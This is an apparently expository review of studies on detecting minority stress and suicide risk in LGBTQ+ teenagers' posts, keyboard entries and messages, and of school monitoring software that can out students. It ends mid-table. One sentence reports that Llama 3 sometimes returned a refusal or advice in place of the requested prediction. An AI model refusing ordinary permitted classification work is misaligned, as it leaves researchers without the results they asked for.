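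Using a network to label posts was reasonable for a study of how people write about stress, but it causes problems when later researchers treat those labels as correct. In the version of the data they use, people labelled 350 posts and the network labelled 12,295. If a team holds back 15% of the posts for testing, only about 50 of the roughly 1,900 test posts will have a human label, so the score will mostly measure agreement with the 2019 network, including its mistakes.

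If the network's labels are 75% accurate, a perfect new classifier would agree with only 75% of them and would seem to be wrong a quarter of the time. In a 2025 comparison, the language model BERT agreed with 84% of the labels in this dataset. Under the same assumption, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 59%, if every disagreement was a new error, to 91%, if every disagreement corrected one of the network's errors.

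Most of the open MiSSoM data has the same weakness, because a model that combined BERT with another kind of neural network labelled 21,937 of the 27,709 posts (79%). That model's F1 against human labels was 0.84. When Cascalheira and colleagues trained simpler models on the open data, the best reached an F1 of 0.869, and they concluded that their features and labels had outperformed earlier neural networks. But the two scores are not comparable, because the new one was measured mainly against the neural network's own labels. A model's output is usually more regular than human judgement and easier to imitate.

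The scores for individual kinds of stress are even higher, such as 0.971 for identity concealment, but these are weighted F1 scores. A weighted F1 averages the F1 for posts that have the label and the F1 for posts that do not, in proportion to the number of posts in each group. When a label is rare, the score therefore depends mostly on the posts without it. If 2% of posts mention concealment, a program that never flags any of them has a weighted F1 of 0.97. The published accuracy, precision and F1 of one of the models, a support vector machine, fit this pattern almost exactly, so it may have detected no concealment at all.

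### How the 2025 models work

*Advancing Minority Stress Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain, Cascalheira and colleagues, 2025) compared many models on both datasets. Its results on MiSSoM+, the restricted part of the data with the original text and human labels, are the most informative because they avoid the circularity. The team trained the models on 70% of these posts, adjusted them on 15% and tested them on the remaining 15%.

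BART, a language model pre-trained to restore damaged text, performed best, with a weighted F1 of 0.859. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached 0.856. BART's first half processes the whole post at once, and its second half processes the text in order. The team fine-tuned BART with four passes through the training posts.

The team's preferred design, RoBERTa-GCN, adds a graph that links posts to words and words to one another. A link between a post and a word is strong if the word occurs often in that post but rarely elsewhere. A link between two words depends on how much more often they appear near each other than chance would predict:

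link strength = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))]

Here p(i, j) is the share of short stretches of text that contain both words, and p(i) and p(j) are the shares that contain each word. The program keeps only positive values. A graph convolutional network (GCN) then updates each post and word with information from its neighbours. After two rounds, a post can gain information from other posts that use the same words, even if those posts have no labels.

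The final probability is a weighted average of the two parts:

P = λ × P(graph) + (1 − λ) × P(text)

The version with BERT worked best at λ = 0.2, which gives the graph's estimate 20% of the weight. If the text model gives a post a 45% probability of stress and the graph gives it 80%, the combined estimate is 52%, just above a 50% threshold for flagging the post.

Chapagain and colleagues conclude that the graph consistently improves detection, but their figures don't support this. RoBERTa-GCN had an F1 of 0.854, slightly below the 0.856 of RoBERTa alone. They also credit the graph with capturing social connections between users, although the graph they describe contains only posts and words. For three of the four graph models, precision, recall and F1 fall in steps of exactly 0.0050, an odd pattern that they don't explain.

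The graph also makes the model harder to use on new posts. *Predictive Insights into LGBTQ+ Minority Stress* (Chapagain, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the graph, with 54,751 nodes and more than seven million links, built from all the posts, including the test posts with their labels hidden. A service would have to add each new post to the graph before the model could score it, whereas BART needs only the text.

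An F1 of about 0.85 is also less impressive than it sounds. In MiSSoM+, 78.6% of posts belong to the larger class, so a program that always chose that class would have a weighted F1 of 0.69. GPT-2, the weakest model in the comparison, had exactly the accuracy, precision and F1 of such a program, so it apparently put every post in the larger class. On the 2019 data, such a program would have a weighted F1 of 0.52, and GPT-2's figures fit the same pattern.

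### ChatGPT's ten examples

In January 2025, the team also tested ChatGPT (OpenAI's GPT-4o) on 869 MiSSoM+ posts. They gave it a prompt with no examples, then one with three labelled examples, then one with ten, half of which expressed stress. The ten-example prompt scored best, with an accuracy of 79.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.74.

According to the published error table, ChatGPT, when given ten examples, correctly flagged 27 of the 186 posts in the smaller class, a recall of 14.5%, and missed the other 159. It wrongly flagged 18 of the 683 posts in the larger class and correctly left 665 unflagged. Overall, it classified only nine more posts correctly than leaving every post unflagged, which would have given an accuracy of 78.6%.

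The weighted F1 hides this failure. F1 was 0.23 for the smaller class and 0.88 for the larger one:

weighted F1 = (186 × 0.23 + 683 × 0.88) / 869 = 0.74

The article gives no error counts for the other two prompts, but its precision, accuracy and F1 figures are enough to estimate them. The same method works for BART.

| Method | Posts found in smaller class (of 186) | False flags (of 683) | Accuracy | F1, smaller class | Weighted F1 |
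|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 78.6% | 0 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | about 88 (47%) | about 239 | 61.2% | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | about 65 (35%) | about 101 | 74.5% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT, ten examples | 27 (14.5%) | 18 | 79.6% | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| BART, fine-tuned | about 137 (74%) | about 77 | 85.5% | 0.69 | 0.86 |

As the number of examples in the prompt rose, ChatGPT flagged fewer posts, whether or not they expressed minority stress. Accuracy improved because most posts did not express it, but recall fell by more than two-thirds. A developer who chose a prompt by accuracy or weighted F1 would have picked the one that missed the most posts expressing minority stress. BART was clearly better than ChatGPT with any of the prompts, but about one in three of its flags was wrong.

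The smaller class may not be the one with stress. In the error table it is, but the article's description of the dataset lists 4,551 posts with stress and 1,238 without, and the 2024 article on the graph model gives the same counts. The class names in these descriptions are probably swapped. Chapagain and colleagues also list 8,264 stress posts in the 2019 data, where Saha and colleagues reported 4,419. If the names are instead swapped in the error table, ChatGPT found 97% of the stress posts but also flagged 159 of the 186 posts without stress. It would then be just as unhelpful, because it would flag nearly everybody.

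Chapagain and colleagues described several kinds of error in the misclassified posts but did not say how common each was. Some posts described a situation and left the reader to infer the stress, as in "I finally told them last week now I can't sleep." Others used a community idiom for staying in the closet, which ChatGPT took literally. Irony also caused errors, as in "Sure, because everyone loves me being queer." Other errors involved posts that mixed good and bad feelings, or self-criticism that contained no openly hateful words.

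Newer models may handle idiom better. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked models to define queer slang from Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary written by its users. For each of two models, they checked 50 answers to each of two prompts by hand. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64%. When the prompt also mentioned queer slang and included an example sentence, these figures rose to 100% and 90%.

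These results suggest that unfamiliar vocabulary is a fixable problem when the context is clear. However, people write Urban Dictionary examples to illustrate a word's meaning, and a distressed teenager's writing may not make the meaning clear. Defining a word is also easier than judging whether the person using it is under stress.

### Minority stress is not suicide risk

None of these classifiers detects suicide risk. Minority stress may contribute to suicidal thoughts, as Kaufman, Meddaoui and colleagues argue in *The roles of minority stress and thwarted belongingness in suicidal ideation*, but many people who fear rejection are not suicidal. A post flagged for minority stress may therefore come from a teenager who dreads telling their grandmother that they are bisexual but is otherwise well.

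A stress classifier can also miss people who are suicidal. Under the MiSSoM rules, distress counted as minority stress only if the writer explicitly linked it to something like stigma or concealment. If a gay student wrote that he wanted to die after failing his exams, his post would be a clear negative, and a model trained on such labels would learn not to flag posts like it.

Datasets on suicidality use different labelling rules. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), two annotators labelled 37,821 posts as suicidal or not, looking for a stated intention, a past attempt or a concrete plan. The posts came from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and from forums on subjects such as social anxiety and geopolitics. None of the forums named in the paper is for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier could also score well on the easier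 comparisons by learning to tell personal distress from politics.

*Beyond the Flag* (2026) uses finer distinctions. A clinician sorted 516 posts into four levels based on the Columbia scale, from mentions of suicide with no personal risk up to attempts. The second level includes both "significant distress" and passive suicidal thoughts, so some posts about minority stress might belong there. The two higher levels depend on suicidal behaviour, which the minority stress labels do not record.

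None of the minority stress teams had people label LGBTQ+ posts for suicidal thoughts. The closest substitute is a feature in Saha and colleagues' classifier that estimates whether each r/lgbt post contains suicidal language. The estimates came from a separate model trained to distinguish r/SuicideWatch posts from posts on popular forums, and nobody checked them against human labels for r/lgbt. Of the 45 most important features the article lists, this feature is the only one not marked as statistically significant.

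Labelling posts on LGBTQ+ forums for suicidality might produce few positive examples, because people tend to disclose suicidal thoughts elsewhere. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) describes a review of 150 people who later posted on r/SuicideWatch. In their earlier posts on other forums, 87% had written nothing explicitly suicidal, and the rest had expressed only vague distress. This is partly because moderators on several mental health forums remove explicit suicidal posts. A program that scanned only r/lgbt could therefore miss most of the forum's suicidal members, even if it classified their posts there accurately.

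### Following a community instead of a person

Errors matter less if the aim is to learn how a whole community is doing. Stevens, Acic and Rhea (2021), in *Natural Language Processing Insight into LGBTQ+ Youth Mental Health*, analysed 39,389 posts (38,389 elsewhere in the article) on r/LGBTeens from January 2020 to the end of January 2021. A program calculated the percentage of words in each post that were on standard lists for anxiety, anger and sadness. The team tracked the averages over time and did not try to identify anyone at risk.

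Anxiety rose after American social distancing orders began in March 2020, while average anger and sadness did not change significantly. The team then sorted the posts that contained anxiety words by topic. The topics, which included coming out to family, discrimination, pronouns, education and attraction to a friend, stayed much the same during the pandemic, but people wrote about them more often. A helpline could use such findings to train its counsellors or prepare for a busy period without knowing who wrote the posts.

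Community totals can tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable in decisions about individuals. If a classifier's error rates stay constant, then:

share flagged = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

If the share of posts that express minority stress rises from 20% to 30%, the share flagged by a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity rises from 24% to 31%. Many individual flags are wrong in both periods, but the increase is still clear, and anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true shares. This fails if the error rates also change. During a pandemic, for example, people may use "scared" more often about a virus and less often about their parents.

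The r/LGBTeens results also need some caution. With so many posts, even tiny changes are statistically significant, and anxiety rose by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Stevens and colleagues link peaks in emotion to school closures, the presidential election and a Supreme Court appointment, but they did not test whether these events caused the peaks. Different people may also have been posting at different times.

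The tone of a forum does not measure its members' suicide risk. r/LGBTeens was less negative than r/Teenagers, a general forum, averaging 42 against 37 on a scale where 100 is the most positive. Yet surveys consistently find more suicidal thoughts among LGBTQ+ teenagers.

Tracking a community is safest when it is large. A weekly stress score for a forum with thousands of anonymous members does not single anyone out, but the same score for a school LGBTQ+ club of eight could easily identify one of them.

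### Public posts and consent

None of the three Reddit teams sought consent from the people who wrote the posts. Stevens and colleagues did not need ethical approval, because their ethics board did not regard the analysis of public data as research on people. Chapagain and colleagues state that informed consent "was neither required nor obtained".

The researchers relied on other protections. They left out usernames and paraphrased the examples they published, because anyone could search for an exact quotation and find the account behind it. Cascalheira and colleagues also divided their data into two tiers. Anyone can download the open version, which has labels and computed features such as word categories but no original text. To get the text, researchers must have ethical approval, explain their purpose, describe how they will protect the data, and agree not to share or sell it.

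These measures reduce the risk of outing, but they do not give the people who wrote the posts a choice. Someone may post on r/questioning because nobody they know will read it, and deleting the post later does not remove it from a copy researchers already have. Chapagain and colleagues acknowledge that people may not expect anyone to analyse what they wrote in a vulnerable moment, and call the lack of consent "ethically significant".

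Consent becomes more important when a classifier leads to action. Saha and colleagues suggest that moderators could keep a "risk list" of members who show signs of minority stress, to offer them help sooner. They also recommend letting members opt in or out, and having a person check each flag before anyone acts on it. Without an opt-in, moderators would be keeping a list of distressed LGBTQ+ people without their knowledge. A leak could do serious harm even if the list contained only pseudonyms.

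In October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free app that scanned the tweets of everyone its user followed and emailed the user when a tweet seemed to show distress. The people it scanned had not agreed to this and were not notified. Critics, including many who wrote openly about their own mental health, warned that a bully or an abusive former partner could use the app to learn when someone was most vulnerable. They also argued that it broke data protection law. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it permanently.

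The tweets were public, but the users who wrote them had not expected software to pick out their worst moments and report them to particular people. For a gay teenager, those people might include the classmates he was writing about. Chapagain and colleagues propose an app that LGBTQ+ people would install themselves and that would remind them to use a coping skill when it detected stress. This would be safer because the alert would go to the person who wrote the text. To be useful, though, the app might need to read private messages and typing as well as public posts.

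## What teenagers type on phones and social media

Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, analysed more than six million pieces of text that American adolescents had typed on their own phones, the kind of text that an app for detecting suicide risk would read. They measured how often teenagers write about suicide in everyday life and how well software can detect this writing.

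### Recording every keystroke

Most of the text came from two groups aged 13 to 18. The first had 208 participants from around New York and Pittsburgh, all with a current depressive, anxiety or substance use disorder. About 65% of them reported active suicidal thoughts at the start, and 29% had attempted suicide in the past year. The second had 257 participants from New York and Chicago, some of whom had current or past depression. A third group, with 30 participants aged 8 to 16 from the St Louis area, was at lower risk.

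Participants installed an app that recorded every character they typed in other apps for 38 days to a year. Software divided the typing into entries, such as messages or web searches, and removed names, places and phone numbers. The app did not record messages they received. Nobody monitored the text as it came in, so flagged entries did not lead to help or a call to the participant's home.

Participants under 18 had to agree to take part and get a caregiver's permission. This is much clearer consent than agreeing to a helpline's terms of service, but requiring permission may have kept out LGBTQ+ teenagers who were hiding their identity at home.

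To test the software, trained staff read all 171,468 entries from 22 participants in the two older groups. Two people labelled each entry and agreed closely (kappa 0.82). They counted any reference to suicide, including jokes and film titles, and found one in 749 entries (0.44%). In the St Louis group, a single reader found references in 34 of 54,221 entries (0.06%).

### A word list beats a language model

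Bloom and colleagues built a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that trigger a flag. They started from lists developed for crisis lines and online therapy, then added teenagers' slang and abbreviations. To prevent obvious mistakes, they also wrote rules that count some words only in combination with others, and some abbreviations only when they stand alone rather than inside an ordinary word.

The researchers compared the lexicon with two of the older lists and with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model's prompt included a summary of the readers' instructions and eight labelled examples.

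| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | False flags in 171,468 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth lexicon | 86% | 57% | 0.68 | about 490 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 36% | 0.51 | about 1,150 |

The lexicon and the language model both did better than the older lists. They found the same share of suicide-related entries, and each left more than 99% of other entries unflagged. But there were 228 other entries for every one about suicide, so a difference in specificity of less than half a percentage point more than doubled the false flags.

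The lexicon had an advantage because the team refined it on 12,000 other entries from the first group. GPT-4o mini had only its eight examples, and a newer or fine-tuned model might well do better. The test covered 22 writers and accuracy varied widely among them, so the ranking could change with a different set of teenagers. In the St Louis group, the lexicon's F1 fell to 0.40, probably because suicide-related entries were so rare. The team did not test GPT-4o mini on that group.

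When the team ran the lexicon on everything the two older groups had typed, it flagged 0.39% of entries in the first group and 0.31% in the second. Bloom and colleagues report that suicide-related language made up 0.06% to 0.39% of entries, a range that combines a human count at the lower end with the lexicon's flags at the upper end. Staff read all 8,247 entries flagged in the first group and judged only 4,399 to be about suicide, or about 0.2% of that group's entries.

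### What the flagged entries meant

Only an estimated 14.5% of those 4,399 entries expressed serious, current, first-person thoughts of suicide or suicidal behaviour. About 20% were jokes or exaggeration. Others expressed concern for a friend, mentioned a celebrity's death, or reported that someone had told the writer to kill themselves. Little more than half of the lexicon's flags were about suicide at all, so roughly one flag in 13 marked serious, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the writer.

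A word list can do little to separate serious entries from casual ones, because a teenager who has missed a bus may type the same abbreviation as one who is planning suicide. The team therefore gave GPT-4o mini the second task of deciding whether each flagged entry was serious, current and about the writer. The prompt included three labelled examples and up to 100 other entries the person had typed within an hour of the flagged one, with their times and the apps used.

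The model found 65% of the serious entries, and 34% of the entries it selected were serious. If the lexicon flagged 1,000 entries, 77 of them serious, the model would send about 147 to a human reviewer, including 50 of the serious ones. The reviewer would have far less to read but would never see the other 27 serious entries.

The second step, filtering the lexicon's flags with GPT-4o mini, did help to distinguish people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from those without. In the first group of participants, the odds that the lexicon would flag any given entry were 1.33 times as high for people with such a history, and filtering raised this odds ratio to 2.70. In the second group, it rose from 1.35 to 2.38. Jokes about suicide were equally common in people with and without such a history, which may be why filtering them out helped. However, a history can go back years, so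 these results do not show that the method can detect when someone is in danger.

The timing of the entries would also matter to any service that acted on them. Entries were most likely to be flagged between midnight and 6 a.m., when school counsellors are off duty and many other services are closed.

### Five hospital admissions

*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) examined what people typed in the 30 days before a suicide-related hospital admission. Five participants from the first group had keyboard data from this period. Four had attempted suicide the day before admission. All five were cisgender, and the article does not give their sexual orientation.

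The team compared each person's last ten days before admission with their average over the whole study. Suicidal language and negative messages both increased in four of the five participants, although the team writes in the article's discussion that suicidal language increased in all of them. The sharpest increases in suicidal language came in the last five days. One participant's rate on the day before admission was 11 times their average.

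Such large increases can come from small counts. If a teenager types 200 entries a day and the lexicon flags 0.4% of them, the average is 0.8 flags a day, so nine flags in one day would be an 11-fold increase. Some participants also had increases earlier in the month that did not lead to an admission.

The study analysed only participants who were admitted to hospital, so it cannot show how often an increase is a false alarm. Measuring that would require counting similar increases among the 200 or so participants who were not admitted. If 40 of them had one at some point, a system that detected four of the five admissions would have raised at least 40 false alarms. The four-in-five figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 96%.

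The case studies are more useful for showing what the software missed. Two clinicians read the last ten days of entries and found conflicts with friends and family that the automatic topic analysis mostly missed. One participant was dealing with a friend's suicidal behaviour, but the lexicon did not detect this because the messages contained no explicit words about suicide.

The study also shows the main practical advantage of typed text. Keyboard data covered 96% of the days before the five were admitted, but they had answered the project's regular survey questions on only 33% of those days. In a crisis, people may stop answering questions but keep messaging their friends.

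### Exaggeration and the value of a friend's reply

A reply can show whether a message was a joke, but the keyboard app recorded only one side of each conversation. A project that collected Instagram messages has both sides. Participants aged 13 to 21 donated their private conversations, with parental consent where needed, and received a $50 gift card. These conversations included messages from friends who had not donated anything. *I'm gonna KMS* (Ali, Qadir and colleagues, 2024; "KMS" means "kill myself") argues that users may legally share conversations they co-own with others, but a friend who had come out in one of those conversations might still object.

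Ali and colleagues found 1,224 conversations from 151 participants that used the language of suicide or self-harm, and divided them into 2,019 shorter exchanges. In 70% of these, the words were exaggeration, humour or general discussion. Of the 151 participants, 98 had both joking and serious conversations, so joking about death is no evidence that someone is safe.

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) used these exchanges to train classifiers. The best was DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. Its first task was to separate messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages, which it did with 99% accuracy, compared with 94% for the best of the older methods. When the team removed the keywords associated with self-harm and suicide, accuracy fell to 88%, so some of its success depended on explicit words.

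A specificity of 99% would still be too low for scanning everything a teenager types. At the rate of 0.44% in the keyboard study, a classifier with that specificity and 98% recall would have a precision of only 30%.

Sorting the exchanges into disclosures about oneself, talk about other people, and exaggeration was harder. DistilBERT was 89% accurate on single messages and 91% accurate on exchanges of 15 to 20 messages. Context helped most with talk about other people, where F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.92. For disclosures about oneself, recall rose only from 73% to 79%. Of the 83 errors the team categorized, the most common kind, with 39 cases, was classing a genuine disclosure as exaggeration.

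Qadir and colleagues describe a message about wanting to die that the model misclassified as exaggeration when given the message alone, but classified correctly when also given the friend's alarmed reply. In another exchange, a friend's laughter helped show that an apparent mention of self-harm was harmless.

The article gives no simple baseline for the three-way task. If the counts in its table are right, always answering "exaggeration" would be correct about 63% of the time. The text swaps the figures for exaggeration and personal disclosure, but the table fits Ali and colleagues' findings better. The 91% may also be too high. The team created extra examples by replacing words with synonyms and translating text into German and back. It is unclear whether reworded copies of the same exchange ended up in both the training and test data.

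### Forecasting from earlier posts

Both Instagram tasks involve recognising what someone has already written. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict, from a teenager's earlier posts alone, whether they would later write about their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The posts came from the public forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch support service, where 12- to 18-year-olds discuss their problems.

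The team first trained a classifier on 2,007 labelled posts and used it to label the rest of the forum. It identified 284 users who had written a suicidal post after at least one earlier contribution, and 7,256 who had written no suicidal posts. The forecasting model, EARLY-SIB, uses up to 30 of each person's earlier posts and replies. Like the krisenchat classifier, it processes them in order with a language model and a recurrent network. A second language model processes the titles and tags of the threads the person took part in, and a final layer combines the two results.

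| Method | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.52 | 54% | 4% |
| Llama 3, prompted with titles and tags | 0.57 | 21% | 9% |
| Earlier design for detecting depression | 0.67 | 71% | 7% |
| EARLY-SIB | 0.73 | 71% | 10% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives about 0.5. EARLY-SIB clearly did better than chance, but it would flag about 2,000 of the forum's 7,540 users to find 200 of the 284 it was meant to find. Llama 3 did badly partly because it sometimes returned a refusal or advice for the young person instead of a prediction.

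The model forecasts the disclosure of suicidal thoughts, not their onset. The annotators counted posts about past suicidal thoughts as positive, so someone who wrote about a crisis from two years earlier would count as a future case, while a user who became suicidal but never said so on the forum would count as a non-case. The warning time can also be very short. For 23% of users, the earlier contribution that most influenced the prediction came less than a day before the disclosure.

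Some of the earlier posts may also have contained suicidal content, because the classifier meant to remove such posts missed about 9% of them in testing. A missed post would make the later disclosure easier to predict.

### Do these programs misread LGBTQ+ teenagers?

None of these studies reports how often its software was wrong for LGBTQ+ participants, although two had the information to do so.

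| Study | Were LGBTQ+ participants identified? | Results for them |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, keyboard entries | Yes | Flagged more often; no error rates |
| Treves and colleagues, hospital admissions | All five cisgender; orientation not given | None |
| Qadir and colleagues, Instagram messages | Yes, 77 of 151 in the source data | Language of nonbinary participants only; no error rates |
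| Blum and colleagues, forum posts | No | None |

Qadir and colleagues found that nonbinary participants were more likely than expected to disclose their own experiences and less likely to exaggerate. If this is generally true, a program that tends to mistake disclosures for jokes would be particularly harmful to nonbinary people. But the category included only 14 people, some of whom preferred not to state a gender, and the analysis treated every exchange as independent, so a few talkative participants could have produced the result.

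In the keyboard study, the lexicon flagged a larger share of entries from sexual and gender minority participants than from others. Bloom and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these teenagers wrote about suicide more often or the lexicon was biased. Harassment could also contribute to the difference. *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), which compared Instagram messages from 173 young people, found that the 86 who were LGBTQ+ had more high-risk interactions online. If a teenager tells a friend that someone told them to kill themselves, the lexicon will flag the entry even though the teenager has expressed no suicidal thoughts.

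The team already has data that could resolve much of this uncertainty. Staff have read every flag from the first group and rejected 3,848 of them, which is about 1.8 false flags per 1,000 entries. Calculating that rate separately for LGBTQ+ and other participants would show whether the lexicon produces more false flags for one group. The staff's labels would also show how many of the correct flags were jokes or reports of abuse. Measuring missed entries would take more work because someone would have to read a large sample of unflagged text from both groups.

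It is not known whether reclaimed slurs, in-group humour or talk of gender dysphoria cause false flags for suicide. Research on hate speech gives some reason to suspect that reclaimed slurs do. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five language models against the judgements of gender-queer annotators and found that the models often labelled reclaimed slurs as harmful. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, two toxicity classifiers also gave their highest scores to text with reclaimed slurs. When the slang was compared by group, one classifier rated gay men's slang most toxic and the other bisexual women's.

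A suicide classifier that treats toxic language as a sign of humour could dismiss a gay teenager's real disclosure as a joke because it contains a reclaimed slur. Qadir and colleagues found that exaggerated messages had higher toxicity scores than the other kinds, but they warn against making this inference. A test for this error would need both suicidal and non-suicidal messages containing reclaimed slurs, labelled by people who use those words, as well as similar messages without them.

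Programs also need to be tested on writing about dysphoria, for both false alarms and missed cases. Ali and colleagues quote a 15-year-old who linked dysphoria to past self-harm. Setting a program to ignore dysphoria might reduce false alarms, but it could also miss cases like this one.

Even a correct flag can out a teenager. The keyboard study's examples of suicide-related text include a search for the crisis line of The Trevor Project, an LGBTQ+ service, and an adult who saw that flag could easily guess that the teenager was LGBTQ+. The recording app also stored the name of the app in which each entry was typed. If that app was Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, its name could reveal the teenager's sexuality even if the message did not.

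## School monitoring software and the outing of students

The teenagers in the keyboard study had agreed to the recording, and nobody acted on what they typed. American schools run comparable software on the laptops and accounts they give to students, and a flag can lead to a call to a principal, a parent or the police. In *Hand in Hand*, a summer 2025 survey by the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, 89% of teachers and 87% of high school students said their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of parents said the same.

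Gaggle and GoGuardian are two of the largest suppliers of school monitoring software. About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students. GoGuardian told two US senators in 2021 that it covered more than 9.5 million accounts.

### From a student's account to a phone call

Gaggle monitors students' school accounts, whatever device they use. According to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026), a school gives the company access to its Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 system, and the software scans emails, documents, chats and images. This covers students who log in on their own phones at the weekend, as well as notifications that social media sites send to a school email address.

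The software uses a word list and machine learning to find possible signs of self-harm, violence, bullying or drug use, then sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. Gaggle sorts flagged material into three tiers, called "violations", "questionable content" and "possible student situations". The last tier is for apparent emergencies, such as a suicide threat. In these cases Gaggle phones school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

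Human review should catch obvious mistakes, but critics cited by Cai say Gaggle relies on low-paid contractors who must get through hundreds of incidents an hour. At 300 an hour, a reviewer has 12 seconds to judge each one, such as whether a poem about death was written for a class. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock and ten used AI to flag students, but only six mentioned a team of reviewers.

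In *GoGuardian*, Maass, Barnett and Kelley analysed GoGuardian alerts that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, got from school districts through public records requests in 2022 and 2023. The company's basic product flags a web page if its source code contains a listed word, even if the student never saw that word. An optional feature called Smart Alerts raises an alert when a model is at least 50% confident that a page is explicit. If that confidence were well calibrated, at least half the alerts would be correct. Among dozens of Smart Alerts from one Texas district, Maass and colleagues found only two cases of explicit material, plus a few searches about self-harm.

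A separate product, Beacon, scans searches, email, social media and web apps for suicide risk. It did better in the few records that districts released. Most of the roughly two dozen alerts from a Florida district were for plainly suicidal searches, although one student had only been looking for a crossword answer. Many of the absurd flags that critics quote came from GoGuardian's web filter rather than from Beacon.

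### What reporters saw in Vancouver, Washington

The most detailed picture of what these alerts contain comes from almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Vancouver Public Schools mistakenly gave reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press access to them after the reporters requested records about its monitoring. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes poems, college essays, an online diary and role-play with AI chatbots. Chatbot makers have begun to send alerts of their own.

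In the year to October 2024, Gaggle sent the district alerts about nearly 2,200 students, a tenth of its enrolment. At one arts school it was about one in four students, perhaps because they do more creative writing. Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for threats of violence. Many of the alerts were serious, but many were false alarms, such as one about an essay on the importance of consent. One student had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

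Bryan and Lurye do not report how many of the 1,000 documents came from students who were actually suicidal, so the precision of the alerts is unknown. A school should expect many false flags, as in the earlier example, which had about twelve for every correct one. One counsellor told the reporters about receiving three or four alerts a month, which seems a manageable workload. In about half of these cases, the district contacted parents immediately.

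At least six students in the released screenshots had written about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria, and the alerts may have outed them to school officials. The reporters could not tell from the screenshots whether any of them were already out at school. The diary belonged to a gay teenager struggling with homophobic parents. An immediate call home could be dangerous for a student in that position.

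No password protected the screenshots, so the reporters, or anyone else with a link, could read a student's writing with the name attached. Gaggle has since changed its system so that after 72 hours only people logged in to a Gaggle account can see a screenshot. It said it had already been working on this feature. It leaves links open until then because emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. That is a fair reason not to require a password, which a contact might forget, but a one-time code sent to the same phone would add little delay and would prevent people with only a forwarded link from reading the student's writing during those three days.

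### Minneapolis, Durham and the word "gay"

Privacy International's *School monitoring software flags LGBTQ+ content as "pornographic"* reports that administrators in Minneapolis told parents, without giving any context, that Gaggle had flagged their children's writing for mentioning suicide, "gay" and "lesbian". LA School Report found that "gay" and "lesbian" were then on Gaggle's list of several thousand words, and that the company maintained they were necessary. Bullies use both words as insults, which is some reason to include them, but a word list cannot distinguish an insult from a student describing themselves.

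Durham Public Schools in North Carolina began piloting Gaggle in 2021, and most staff who answered surveys found it helpful. An LGBTQ+ advocate then told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Glenn Thompson, a student in his final year, said Gaggle had alerted school officials to something private that a classmate wrote for a mental health assignment after the teacher promised confidentiality. He said nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the pilot. Both stories were second-hand, but the board took them seriously and voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

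Downes reports in *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns* that Gaggle dropped "gay" and "lesbian" from its keyword list, citing greater acceptance of queer students in schools. GoGuardian removed its LGBTQ+ terms at around the same time. EFF welcomed both changes but warned that pages about LGBTQ+ subjects would often still be flagged because they contain other listed words.

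The records that Maass and colleagues obtained in 2023 support this warning. In one Texas district, GoGuardian flagged more than 75 websites with words such as "transgender" or "gay" in their addresses in about a month. The listed words it found on these sites were usually "sex" or "sexual". One flagged page was a research paper on family rejection and suicide attempts among transgender adults. Online "Am I gay?" quizzes also triggered flags, both before and after the change. In one 2022 case, a Smart Alert recorded that a student had searched for such a quiz before school and opened it, and classed this as an "explicit" incident.

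### Why removing words is not enough

Removing "gay" from a keyword list prevents only the alerts triggered by that word. If a girl writes that she wants to die because her parents found out about her girlfriend, the words about dying will still trigger an alert, and whoever opens it will learn about the girlfriend. The student in Durham was reportedly outed by an alert about self-harm rather than identity. The Vancouver figures cover a period after Gaggle changed its list, so other words probably triggered the alerts about the six students there.

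Schools could ask for alerts that show only the flagged sentence or hide words about identity. This would protect some students but endanger others. The text that outs a student can also show that the student is afraid of their parents, and a counsellor who sees only "I want to die" may phone those parents at once.

Limiting who sees the full text and what they pass on would be safer. One trained counsellor could read it, talk to the student first if there is time, and tell the parents about the danger without giving the reason for it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) gives some idea of which readers students would accept.

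| Who would receive the information | LGBTQ+ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
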